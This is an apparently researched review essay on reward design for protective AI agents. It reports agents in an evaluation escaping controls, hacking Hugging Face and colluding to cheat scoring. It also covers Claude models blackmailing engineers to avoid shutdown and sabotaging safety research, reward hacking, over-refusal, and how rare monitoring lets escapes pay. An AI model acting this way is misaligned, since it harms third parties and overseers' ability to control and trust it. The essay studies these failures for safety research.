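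This works well on the mathematics and question-answering tasks in the paper. On 500 mathematics problems, a small model trained only for accuracy solved 77.8% with an average of 2.1 tool calls. The same model trained by Li and colleagues' method solved 80.0% with an average of 0.9 calls. They did not study safety, so applying their rule to the disk-space example is only an illustration.

Deleting without a check takes one call, and checking first takes two. Suppose a rollout succeeds if it frees the space without destroying the only copy of any data. Then 95% of unchecked rollouts succeed, and one such success is enough to set the standard at one call. If α is 1, an agent gets a tool score of 1 for skipping the check and 0.37 for checking.

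The luckiest rollout sets this standard, even if its shortcut is usually dangerous. If deleting without checking destroyed the only copy of the data half the time, four such attempts would still have a 94% chance of including at least one success.

Training begins with a weighted sum of the task score and the tool score. The weights that gave the highest accuracy in the paper were 0.6 for the task and 0.4 for tool use. With these weights, and ignoring an adjustment Li and colleagues make to the total, skipping the check scores 0.97 on average and checking scores 0.75. Checking would score higher only if the risk were above 42%.

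The second stage of training ranks the rollouts in a group instead of adding their scores. One rollout dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Rollouts that no other rollout dominates get rank 1, those dominated only by rank-1 rollouts get rank 2, and so on.

| Rollout | Task score | Tool score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, nothing lost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
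| Check, nothing lost | 1 | 0.37 | 2 |
| No check, only copy destroyed | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The careful rollout and the one that destroyed the file get the same rank, because neither dominates the other. The weights place the careful rollout higher within that rank. But Li and colleagues designed the method so that no rollout can overtake one with a better rank, so the lucky shortcut would stay in first place even with a very large weight on the task.

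Developers could fix this by counting a rollout as successful only if it includes the check. The standard would then be two calls, and skipping the check would lower the tool score to 0.37, because the formula penalizes too few calls as well as too many. A fixed call budget, like the one Ye and colleagues use, would also work if it were large enough to include the check.

### Comparing whole rollouts

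Agarwal and colleagues include both a protective reward and a length penalty in their training. At each turn, their agent writes a plan and may add an explicit safety check. It then calls a tool, gives its final answer or refuses, and refusing ends the rollout. The agent makes four attempts at each task, and GPT-4o compares them in pairs. The reward for an attempt is

reward = alignment score + format score − length penalty

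An attempt gets 1 alignment point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie, so the alignment score runs from 0 to 3. The format score, from 0 to 2, is for output that a program can read. For a turn of L tokens, the length penalty is

max(0, (L − 400) / 400)

GPT-4o receives the whole rollout, including the agent's reasoning, so it can favour an early refusal over a late stop. Its instructions are to favour immediate refusal of harmful tasks, mark down refusals of harmless ones, and prefer helpful completion in doubtful cases.

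The alignment score is relative. The six comparisons in a group always add up to six points, so four careless attempts still average 1.5 points each, and training reinforces whichever was least careless.

In one example from the paper, a user asked for a summary of recent research on sound therapy. The agent scored 2.5 when it found and read a research file, 2 when it refused, and 1 and 0.5 on two attempts where it answered from memory. Agarwal and colleagues regard refusal as the right fallback when the agent can't verify its answer. But the request was harmless, so this ranking conflicts with the judge's instructions and could encourage over-refusal.

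The length penalty can outweigh the alignment score. A turn of 1,600 tokens incurs a penalty of (1,600 − 400) / 400 = 3, which is the full range of the alignment score. An attempt that includes one such turn and wins every comparison only ties with an attempt that loses every comparison but keeps its turns short, if their format scores are equal. Splitting the 1,600 tokens evenly over four turns would avoid the penalty. The paper doesn't specify a cap on the penalty or how to combine penalties from several turns. If they add up, two turns of 1,000 tokens also incur a penalty of 3.

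In practice, the trained models' safety checks averaged at most 81 tokens per turn, which would add only about 0.2 to the penalty even in a turn already over 400 tokens. The penalty matters more for models that reason at length. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average on harmless tasks fell from 1,172 tokens per turn to 262 after training. It also almost stopped using the explicit check, which appeared in only 0.1% of its turns. Before training, it had spent an average of 88 tokens per turn on checks in harmful tasks.

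Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the model's rigid style of reasoning. The length penalty may also have contributed, but they did not isolate its effect. The model did not refuse fewer harmful tasks after losing the check, perhaps because its ordinary reasoning covered the same points.

The researchers trained three models on Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of about 2,000 tasks, and tested them on other benchmarks. These included AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones, and Agent Security Bench, which tests prompt injection. In the table, the injected instructions appear in the user's prompt.

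| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
| Injections that succeeded | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

The three models refused between 74% and 94% of harmful tasks before training, and between 87% and 89% after it. The reward seems to have moved them towards a similar balance between safety and usefulness instead of making each one safer. Qwen2.5 did about half as much harm on AgentHarm as before. Phi-4 had been refusing nearly half of the harmless tasks, so it became more useful, but it also became slightly more harmful.

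Agarwal and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the safety check and the refusal tool without training either model. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from zero to over 90%, but the zero is misleading because neither model had a refusal tool before. GPT-5's harm score fell much less, from 0.11 to 0.06, and the model began refusing 24% of harmless tasks.

In one of two further experiments testing parts of the method with Qwen2.5, GPT-4o judged each attempt separately instead of comparing pairs. The trained model then refused 79% of harmful tasks instead of 87%, and more injections succeeded. This supports comparing attempts, but GPT-4o could only judge each attempt "appropriate" or "inappropriate", and a more detailed score might have worked as well as comparison.

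The other experiment removed the explicit safety check. The refusal rate on harmful tasks fell to 59%, and the success rate of injections in the user's prompt rose from 42% to 49%. But the success rate of injections hidden in tool results fell from 33% to 24%, although the paper's text describes an increase. The model also completed more harmless tasks without the check. The evidence that Qwen2.5 needs an explicit check is therefore mixed.

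### Scoring each part of a rollout

A more detailed score is the aim of Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*. They give each rollout four scores:

- Tool-use safety covers which tools the agent used and in what order.
- Argument safety covers the inputs it gave them.
- Response safety covers its final message.
- Helpfulness covers whether it achieved the user's legitimate goal.

GPT-5.1 writes a list of yes-or-no criteria for each task. If p is the weighted share of criteria that a rollout meets for one score, then

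score = 2p − 1

reward = Σ wᵢ × scoreᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Each score runs from −1 to 1, and the weights wᵢ are fixed for each type of task. A language model checks whether the agent refused, and ordinary programs check every other criterion.

Suppose the four scores in the disk-space example have equal weights, and the criteria for tool use are checking for a backup and calling the deletion tool. An agent that skips the check meets one of these two criteria, so its tool-use score is 0. If it meets all the other criteria, its reward is 0.75, compared with 1 for an agent that checks. Training then favours the check in every group that contains both kinds of attempt, whether or not a file is lost. A penalty of more than 0.25 for the extra step would reverse this. Developers can also mark the check as non-negotiable, so that skipping it penalises the whole tool-use score.

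Loye and colleagues limit each conversation to four turns and a fixed number of tokens, without penalizing individual steps. A rollout that runs out of tokens gets −0.5, whatever the agent had done by then, while one that finishes but fails every criterion gets −1. An agent that uses up its tokens on careful checks also gets −0.5, so a tight limit could discourage precautions much as a step penalty would. The researchers also deduct 0.6 if the agent leaves out its reasoning before the final response, to stop it from skipping the reasoning as a shortcut.

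Three models were trained on 2,353 artificial tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful, 235 were ambiguous and 118 were harmless. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Average risk combines four safety benchmarks, and tool accuracy comes from a test of ordinary function calls.

| Training | Average risk | Tool accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| Simple rules about tools and refusals | 24.2% | 80.8% |
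| Safe-or-unsafe verdict from a guard model | 26.0% | 79.2% |
| Imitation of safe rollouts | 39.1% | 57.6% |
| RUBAS | 15.9% | 79.5% |

The advantage was smaller on the larger Qwen3-14B, where average risk was 24.8% with RUBAS and 26.4% with the simple rules. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, RUBAS lowered risk from 37.1% to 28.2%. Several other methods had lower risk scores on that model, but they destroyed its ability to use tools. The model with the lowest average risk in the study, 6.9%, got none of the ordinary function calls right.

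Loye and colleagues then retrained Qwen3-8B several times, leaving out one of the four scores each time. Safety, measured as 100% minus average risk, was 84.1% with the full method. It fell to 72.1% without the response safety score and to 78.4% without the tool-use safety score. Removing the helpfulness score lowered tool accuracy by about two points and made the model slightly safer.

Removing the argument safety score raised safety to 90.3% and lowered tool accuracy from 79.5% to 75.7%, the opposite of what a developer would expect from the score's name. The criteria for arguments include whether the inputs are correct, so the score may work partly as a second reward for helpfulness.

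In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the disk-space problem, a user asks the agent to clear "unnecessary files" without saying which ones. Most of the models trained by other methods deleted files, but the RUBAS model asked for confirmation first. A single example can't show how often it would ask. Loye and colleagues still recommend human confirmation for high-impact actions, because their training tasks may not reflect the ambiguity of real requests.

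### Adding precautions after training

Developers can also add precautions without retraining the agent. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this to prevent in-context reward hacking, in which an agent gets better at its goal during a task by behaving less safely. This happens without training, as the agent responds to feedback from its surroundings. In one simulated task, an agent had to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. When the system blocked the deletion of a protected item, the agent tried to get around the protection by changing the item's status.

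LCO first prompts the model to list safety constraints for the task. It then generates several possible actions, combines and varies them, and has GPT-4o choose one that is both safe and effective. If every action is unsafe, the agent stops. In simulated tasks, this reduced the share of rollouts with unsafe behaviour from 31.69% to 6.99% for GPT-3.5, and from 21.53% to 4.17% for Qwen2.5-72B. For GPT-4, the rate started at 22.22%, but the paper reports the final rate as both 6.99% and 0.69%.

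Wan and colleagues define helpfulness as promoting the task while strictly following safety constraints. On their ten-point scale, breaking a constraint to finish the task earns at most 2, while a well-explained refusal can earn 9 or 10. With LCO, GPT-4's average fell only from 7.57 to 7.28, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 6.24. But since justified refusals count as helpful, these averages don't show how many tasks the agents finished. Wan and colleagues use this definition only for evaluation, but as a training reward it would give little credit for progress made by breaking a constraint.

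The precautions also use a lot of computing. Wan and colleagues measured this with different numbers of initial candidate actions.

| Initial candidates | Unsafe rollouts | Tokens per task | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCO not used | 18.84% | 1,030 | 2.56 s |
| 1 | 8.57% | 2,010 | 4.50 s |
| 3 | 4.35% | 4,890 | 9.30 s |
| 5 | 4.29% | 6,830 | 12.50 s |

Using LCO with one candidate takes about 9,500 extra tokens per unsafe rollout prevented. Going from one candidate to three takes about 68,000, and going from three to five takes over 3 million, though the last figure rests on a difference of 0.06 percentage points, which is probably noise. A penalty for token use would therefore eliminate the extra candidates long before it eliminated LCO with one candidate, provided that the reward also penalized unsafe rollouts realistically.

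Agents may be more likely to take unsafe shortcuts when they meet obstacles. When Wan and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool errors per rollout from zero to two, unsafe behaviour by GPT-3.5 without LCO rose from 10% to 32%. The rate fell to 8% with a maximum of three errors, perhaps because the agent gave up sooner. GPT-4 showed no similar rise, so this is weak evidence about agents in general.

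*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate guard model to inspect each tool call before it happens. The guard judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe. Its reward starts at 1 and falls by a third for each wrong judgement. Missing a dangerous call therefore lowers the reward by as much as raising a false alarm, although the two mistakes can have very different consequences.

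When the guard flags an action, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else. Some existing guards end the task instead, which also stops any legitimate work. Mou and colleagues report that their approach reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average and improved completion of harmless tasks by about 10% when attackers injected instructions.

A good guard also has to avoid false alarms. In one test, GPT-4o caught every dangerous call but classified only 56% of all calls correctly. The trained guard caught 89% of the dangerous calls and classified 92% of all calls correctly.

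Training a separate guard keeps its protective reward apart from the agent's efficiency reward, so penalizing the agent for extra steps doesn't make the guard less careful. But an agent that trains with the guard in place may come to rely on it, as agents can with the vetoes described earlier.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several models acting as agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet while OpenAI was evaluating their cybersecurity skills. They did serious damage outside the tests, compromising parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model and acknowledges that the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

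*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises outside investigators' findings that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised shared message board. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the evaluation, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats. OpenAI calls this behaviour reward hacking, according to *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* (Small, 2026).

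An evaluation normally measures a model without changing it, so a reward could have caused this behaviour only through earlier training. Huckins (2026) reports in *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI concluded in its technical report that it had accidentally trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. OpenAI found that, as training went on, the models became more likely to probe their surroundings for weaknesses and to use tools in unexpected ways.

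Among its lessons for alignment, OpenAI lists reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations. It also concludes that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. A reward for completing tasks encourages persistence of every kind. If an agent can't open a file, it might look for another copy or get around a permission setting, and both earn the same reward if they lead to the right answer. Penalising every attempt to get past an obstacle would also discourage the legitimate search for another copy. The reward has to distinguish obstacles the agent may work around from limits it must respect.

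The evidence for what the agents did is stronger than the evidence for why they did it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains, OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their investigation was not set up to verify OpenAI's account of the earlier training.

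The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects that OpenAI's report includes almost none of the models' reasoning. That makes the company's explanation harder for outsiders to assess. The commentary also disputes OpenAI's view that the problem is mostly an ordinary engineering one.

Before OpenAI published its findings, some commentators suspected that training had contributed to the problem. On 8 August, the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's timeline began with a training run in May and guessed that the run was key to what went wrong. OpenAI's later report supports his guess.

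A better reward might have prevented the attack, but this is still conjecture. Testing it would require training the same model with and without a penalty for exceeding its authority. Shen's experiment made a similar comparison on a much smaller model, which broke its rules far less often when the reward penalised violations. But a limit on requests is far simpler than a requirement to stay inside a secure environment.

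Other failures contributed too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, and failed to act on them. Missed violations also weaken a protective reward, because training can penalise only what the developer detects. Suppose an agent can solve a task worth 10 points only by leaving its environment, and keeps those points even if caught. If monitoring catches one escape in 20, the penalty must exceed 200 points to make staying inside the better policy, compared with 20 points if monitoring catches half of all escapes.

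## Whether rewarded protection becomes a lasting disposition

Developers can score only a small part of what an agent does once people are using it, so the disk-space agent has to keep checking for backups without being rewarded for it. Whether it does depends on what it learned in training. It may have learned only to check before deleting files in settings like those in training. It may have learned a general habit of taking precautions, which would also cover emails and databases. Or it may have learned concern for the people whose files it handles, and would adapt its actions to keep them from harm.

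These look alike in training but lead to different predictions elsewhere. The table simplifies them.

| Situation | Trained behaviour only | General habit | Concern for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files, as in training | Checks for a backup | Checks for a backup | Checks for a backup |
| Emailing 10,000 customers | Sends the email | Sends a test email first | Sends a test email first |
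| The list of backups is out of date | Checks the list anyway | Checks the list anyway | Opens the backups or asks the user |
| Another program is wiping the disk | Carries on | Carries on | Stops it or warns the user |

An agent could also pass all these tests because it has learned to do whatever it expects a grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to detect this. They train two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain behaviour and another authority, such as the company's leadership, wants the opposite. The second copy's documents swap the two. The measure is

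gap = how often the first copy shows the behaviour − how often the second copy does

A large positive gap means the model follows what it believes graders reward. Højmark and colleagues found that the gap tended to grow across versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. What the model had read about graders affected its honesty far more in the late version than in the early one.

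The result doesn't show what rewarding protection would produce, but developers could run the same test on the disk-space agent. One copy would read that graders reward speed and users want checks, and the other would read the reverse. If both checked equally often, their checking would not depend on expected reward.

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that training by reward can favour agents that behave well only where someone would notice if they didn't. Suppose two agents negotiate deals by email and must keep their messages confidential. One never leaks, and the other leaks only when the reviewer wouldn't notice. They earn the same reward when a leak would be noticed, but the second earns more when an unnoticed leak rescues the deal. Baum and colleagues add that no behavioural test can rule out the second kind of agent, because it may recognise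 the test.

Their point about reward is sound, and the same logic applies to the penalties for undetected escapes in the previous section. But when two policies earn equal rewards, the reward doesn't determine which one training produces. A rule that applies everywhere may be easier to learn than one with exceptions for unobserved moments. Baum and colleagues accept that such tendencies can influence what a model learns, but reply that nobody can check how the model behaves when it is unobserved. They are demanding something close to proof, though weaker evidence can still make one explanation more likely than another. For the most serious rules, they want developers to make the forbidden action unavailable, which works only for violations that someone can specify in advance.

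### OpenAI's beneficial-traits study

The best evidence that rewarded good behaviour can become a general habit comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a June 2026 OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. It describes a model trained to show fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what might go wrong. The training conversations covered twelve fields, such as medicine, law and engineering, and each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for visitors arriving in 50 minutes. Changing the lights means updating the robots' firmware while most of the robots are working. The criteria favour a workaround or a small trial that engineers can undo.

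These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data made up the other 95%. A baseline model had the same starting point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the standard data.

The beneficial-trait model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for running many tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The paper does not name the 3 evaluations with significant declines.

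Two more models were trained to test whether the effects carried over between subjects. For one, the beneficial-trait conversations were all about health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health and did significantly worse on one. On programming tasks with no honest solution, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The other model received no health or science conversations, yet its gains on health evaluations were similar to those of the full version.

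Another control model was trained on the same conversations as the beneficial-trait model but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not significantly improve on any of ten representative evaluations, while the beneficial-trait model improved on seven. This suggests that the gains came from rewarding beneficial traits rather than from the conversations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues found no loss of task performance on four tests. Scores rose by 4.7 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points on software engineering tasks. Scores also rose in competition mathematics and instruction following, but these gains were statistically uncertain because the samples or effects were smaller. The tests measure the quality of the result, so they don't show whether the model needed more time or tokens.

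The beneficial-trait model's refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where some refusals are appropriate, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. To check whether refusals explained the improvement, the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused. The beneficial-trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

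That average is somewhat inflated, because seven of the 20 evaluations test the trained traits directly. The average gain on the other 13 is about 0.06. The gain on the scheming evaluation was only 0.002, and the score for avoiding deception in written reasoning fell by 0.003. Refusals may account for much of the overall improvement on those two evaluations.

The model may also have become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real users and should be harder to recognise as tests. The beneficial-trait model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, so the artificial tests may overstate the change in ordinary use.

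Some of the examples resemble concern. A user who was about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, said they didn't need a doctor and asked for calming films. The baseline model suggested films, while the beneficial-trait model first warned that stopping suddenly could cause seizures. But the training conversations included medication withdrawal, so the warning could reflect trained behaviour alone.

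### Whether the training lasts

Jagadeesh and colleagues first tested persistence with prompts that told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. These prompts lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the beneficial-trait model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical advice helped both models by about the same amount, so the training had not simply made the beneficial-trait model ignore instructions.

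They then trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Beneficial-trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

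The beneficial-trait model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as the comparison model, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. This comparison is weaker than the earlier ones because the other model had no reinforcement learning. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, standard reinforcement learning might have produced the same resistance. All these experiments come from one company, and there seems to be no independent replication yet.

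### How bad rewards spread

Bad behaviour can generalise too. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI produced the same effect by training models to give wrong answers in a single narrow subject, and it occurred with many different subjects. Training on correct answers did not cause it.

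*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. Models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so developers could often avoid the misalignment by stopping training earlier.

Rewards can cause a model to misbehave more broadly without any deliberately bad examples. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real Anthropic training environments where the cheats worked. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training on chats made it behave well in chats but left it misaligned in agent tasks. Telling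 the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the other misbehavior.

A protective reward that an agent can game may therefore do more harm than no protective reward. If the disk-space agent earns credit for writing "backup verified" without checking, it may learn to deceive people in other tasks. Nobody has shown this for protective rewards in particular, but the cheating is similar.

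Earlier good training doesn't reliably prevent misalignment from spreading. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models that started out less misaligned still became broadly misaligned after narrow harmful training. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), training on synthetic documents failed to stop reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a small model a set of rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it for breaking them. The model learned to break them, and when it gave harmful answers, its reasoning usually included an argument that the rules did not apply. Some effects of the earlier training survived, mostly in situations unlike those where breaking the rules earned reward. Rewarding the model for following the rules while it was also being rewarded for breaking them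 slowed the learning of harmful answers but did not reduce cheating on programming tasks.

Training a model on a good trait can have unwanted effects that are hard to predict from the trait's name. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured how this changed their adherence to others. Similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one affected the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activity when they applied the two values was a better predictor (0.45). The paper also cites evidence that training for empathy can make a model more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer who rewards "protectiveness" should therefore test for side effects such as flattery or false reassurance.

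### Demonstrations and reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that showing a model good behaviour is not enough to form a general habit. In fictional dilemmas, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

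A much smaller dataset of conversations achieved the same result. In these, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant faced no dilemma of its own and took no action in the training conversations, so the improvement in its actions is evidence of a general habit. The model also did better on a wider assessment of misbehaviour.

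By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. But it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training, as one would expect if it had learned protective behaviour only for familiar situations.

The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered a lot. Anthropic used Claude to rewrite each piece of advice to better follow the company's constitution, a document describing the character Claude should have. Without this final step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. The rewriting may have improved the advice in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanations alone accounted for the difference.

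Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI. Training on a large, carefully built set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, so it remains unclear whether the improvement would survive a reward that favours careless work. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

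Khursheed and colleagues found that giving different reasons for the same rules made little difference once they rewarded breaking the rules. This is a limited test of teaching concern, because no version of the rules based the one against harm on what happens to the people harmed. One version gave no reasons, another appealed to the authority of the constitution, and a third derived the rules from American interests. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that reasons also helped much simpler models to generalise, but that later harmless training could erase a behaviour.

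Giving good reasons does not show that a model is concerned about anyone. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model could give different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. They take this as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the character described in its training.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton wants AI systems to have a concern for people that they would want to keep. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people cannot control much more intelligent machines by keeping them submissive, because the machines will find ways around the controls. The only example he could see of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it will still care about people when it is more powerful than they are. He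 expects most of these systems would not want to remove the instincts, because they would not want people to die. He acknowledged that he did not know how to build such systems.

The experiments above show that training can produce habits that spread and sometimes resist change, but they don't come close to testing whether a model able to alter its own training would choose to keep those habits. Balogh's formal model of learned care is an attempt to build such a system, but only in worlds he had described completely in advance.

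Research on caregiving helps clarify what the instincts would have to do. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies the intelligence involved in caregiving. On her account, a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to act independently rather than aiming for a fixed outcome. A penalty for lost files encourages something narrower, because an agent could avoid it by keeping hidden copies of everything. A good caregiver would also want the user to know how her backups work.

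Rousse also discusses the writer Brian Christian, who sees AI training as moving towards this kind of relationship. Developers first wrote behaviour by hand, then designed rewards, and later let systems learn from demonstrations and people's preferences. Christian compares this to raising a child, with the roles eventually reversing as AI becomes more capable than people. He points out that caregivers sometimes act against what a person wants now for their longer-term good. That makes care a risky model for powerful AI, because an adult, such as the climber in an earlier section, can reasonably refuse protection that a small child cannot.

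### Whether a computer can care

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that computers lack the biology of care. Human parents' feelings for their children depend on hormones, brains and bodies, and a language model has no equivalent. If care requires feelings of that kind, training a model to act protectively would produce only an imitation of care.

One reply is that people need protection more than feeling, because an agent that reliably adapts its actions to their welfare keeps them equally safe whether or not it feels anything. Rousse's account is partly compatible with this reply, since he describes care as a set of skills that people can develop, not as a feeling of affection. But he also describes care as things mattering to someone, and quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn".

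Thagard's objection is more serious as a point about reliability. Biology helps explain why many parents keep protecting a child when it requires sacrifice and nobody rewards them. A model's protective habits come from training, and the experiments by Khursheed and colleagues show how later training can work against them. Biology is no guarantee either, since some parents neglect or abuse their children. The practical question is whether training can produce a disposition at least as stable, and no existing test settles that for systems more capable than people.

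### Protection that makes people dependent

Even sincere and reliable protection could leave people worse off. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that people could let machines do so much that they lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilisation. He called this human enfeeblement and compared such people to passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Christian sees enfeeblement as a possible result of bad caregiving, in which AI spoils the people it looks after.

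Rousse thinks people could lose their ability to care about things themselves, which he considers more basic than knowledge. He names four skills that need practice: noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and coordinating with others through requests and promises. An assistant that writes all of someone's difficult messages may save them trouble, but it also removes chances to work out what they want to say. His argument is philosophical, and he doesn't measure how quickly these skills fade or whether people replace them with others.

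Russell's remedy is a culture that values autonomy and ability, while Rousse wants systems that help people express their own concerns instead of speaking for them. Gopnik's account of caregiving suggests another reply, which is that protection is bad care if it makes someone needlessly dependent. The analogy with a mother is limited, because children normally grow up and stop needing her, while people might never catch up with a superintelligent AI.

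Developers can train against some kinds of dependence. In OpenAI's study, the score for avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance rose from 0.825 to 1.000. Refusals on that evaluation also rose from 7% to 40%, but the score improved even where neither model refused.

Lost skills are harder to include in a reward. Heitzig and Potham's agent earns reward when people can reach many goals, but its help counts towards what they can reach, so a person who could do nothing alone might still score highly. An efficiency reward makes the problem worse, because restoring a user's lost file may take the disk-space agent two steps, while teaching her to restore it could take twenty. The benefit of teaching her might appear only months after the rollout ends. To reward it, developers would have to measure what she can still do when the agent is switched off.
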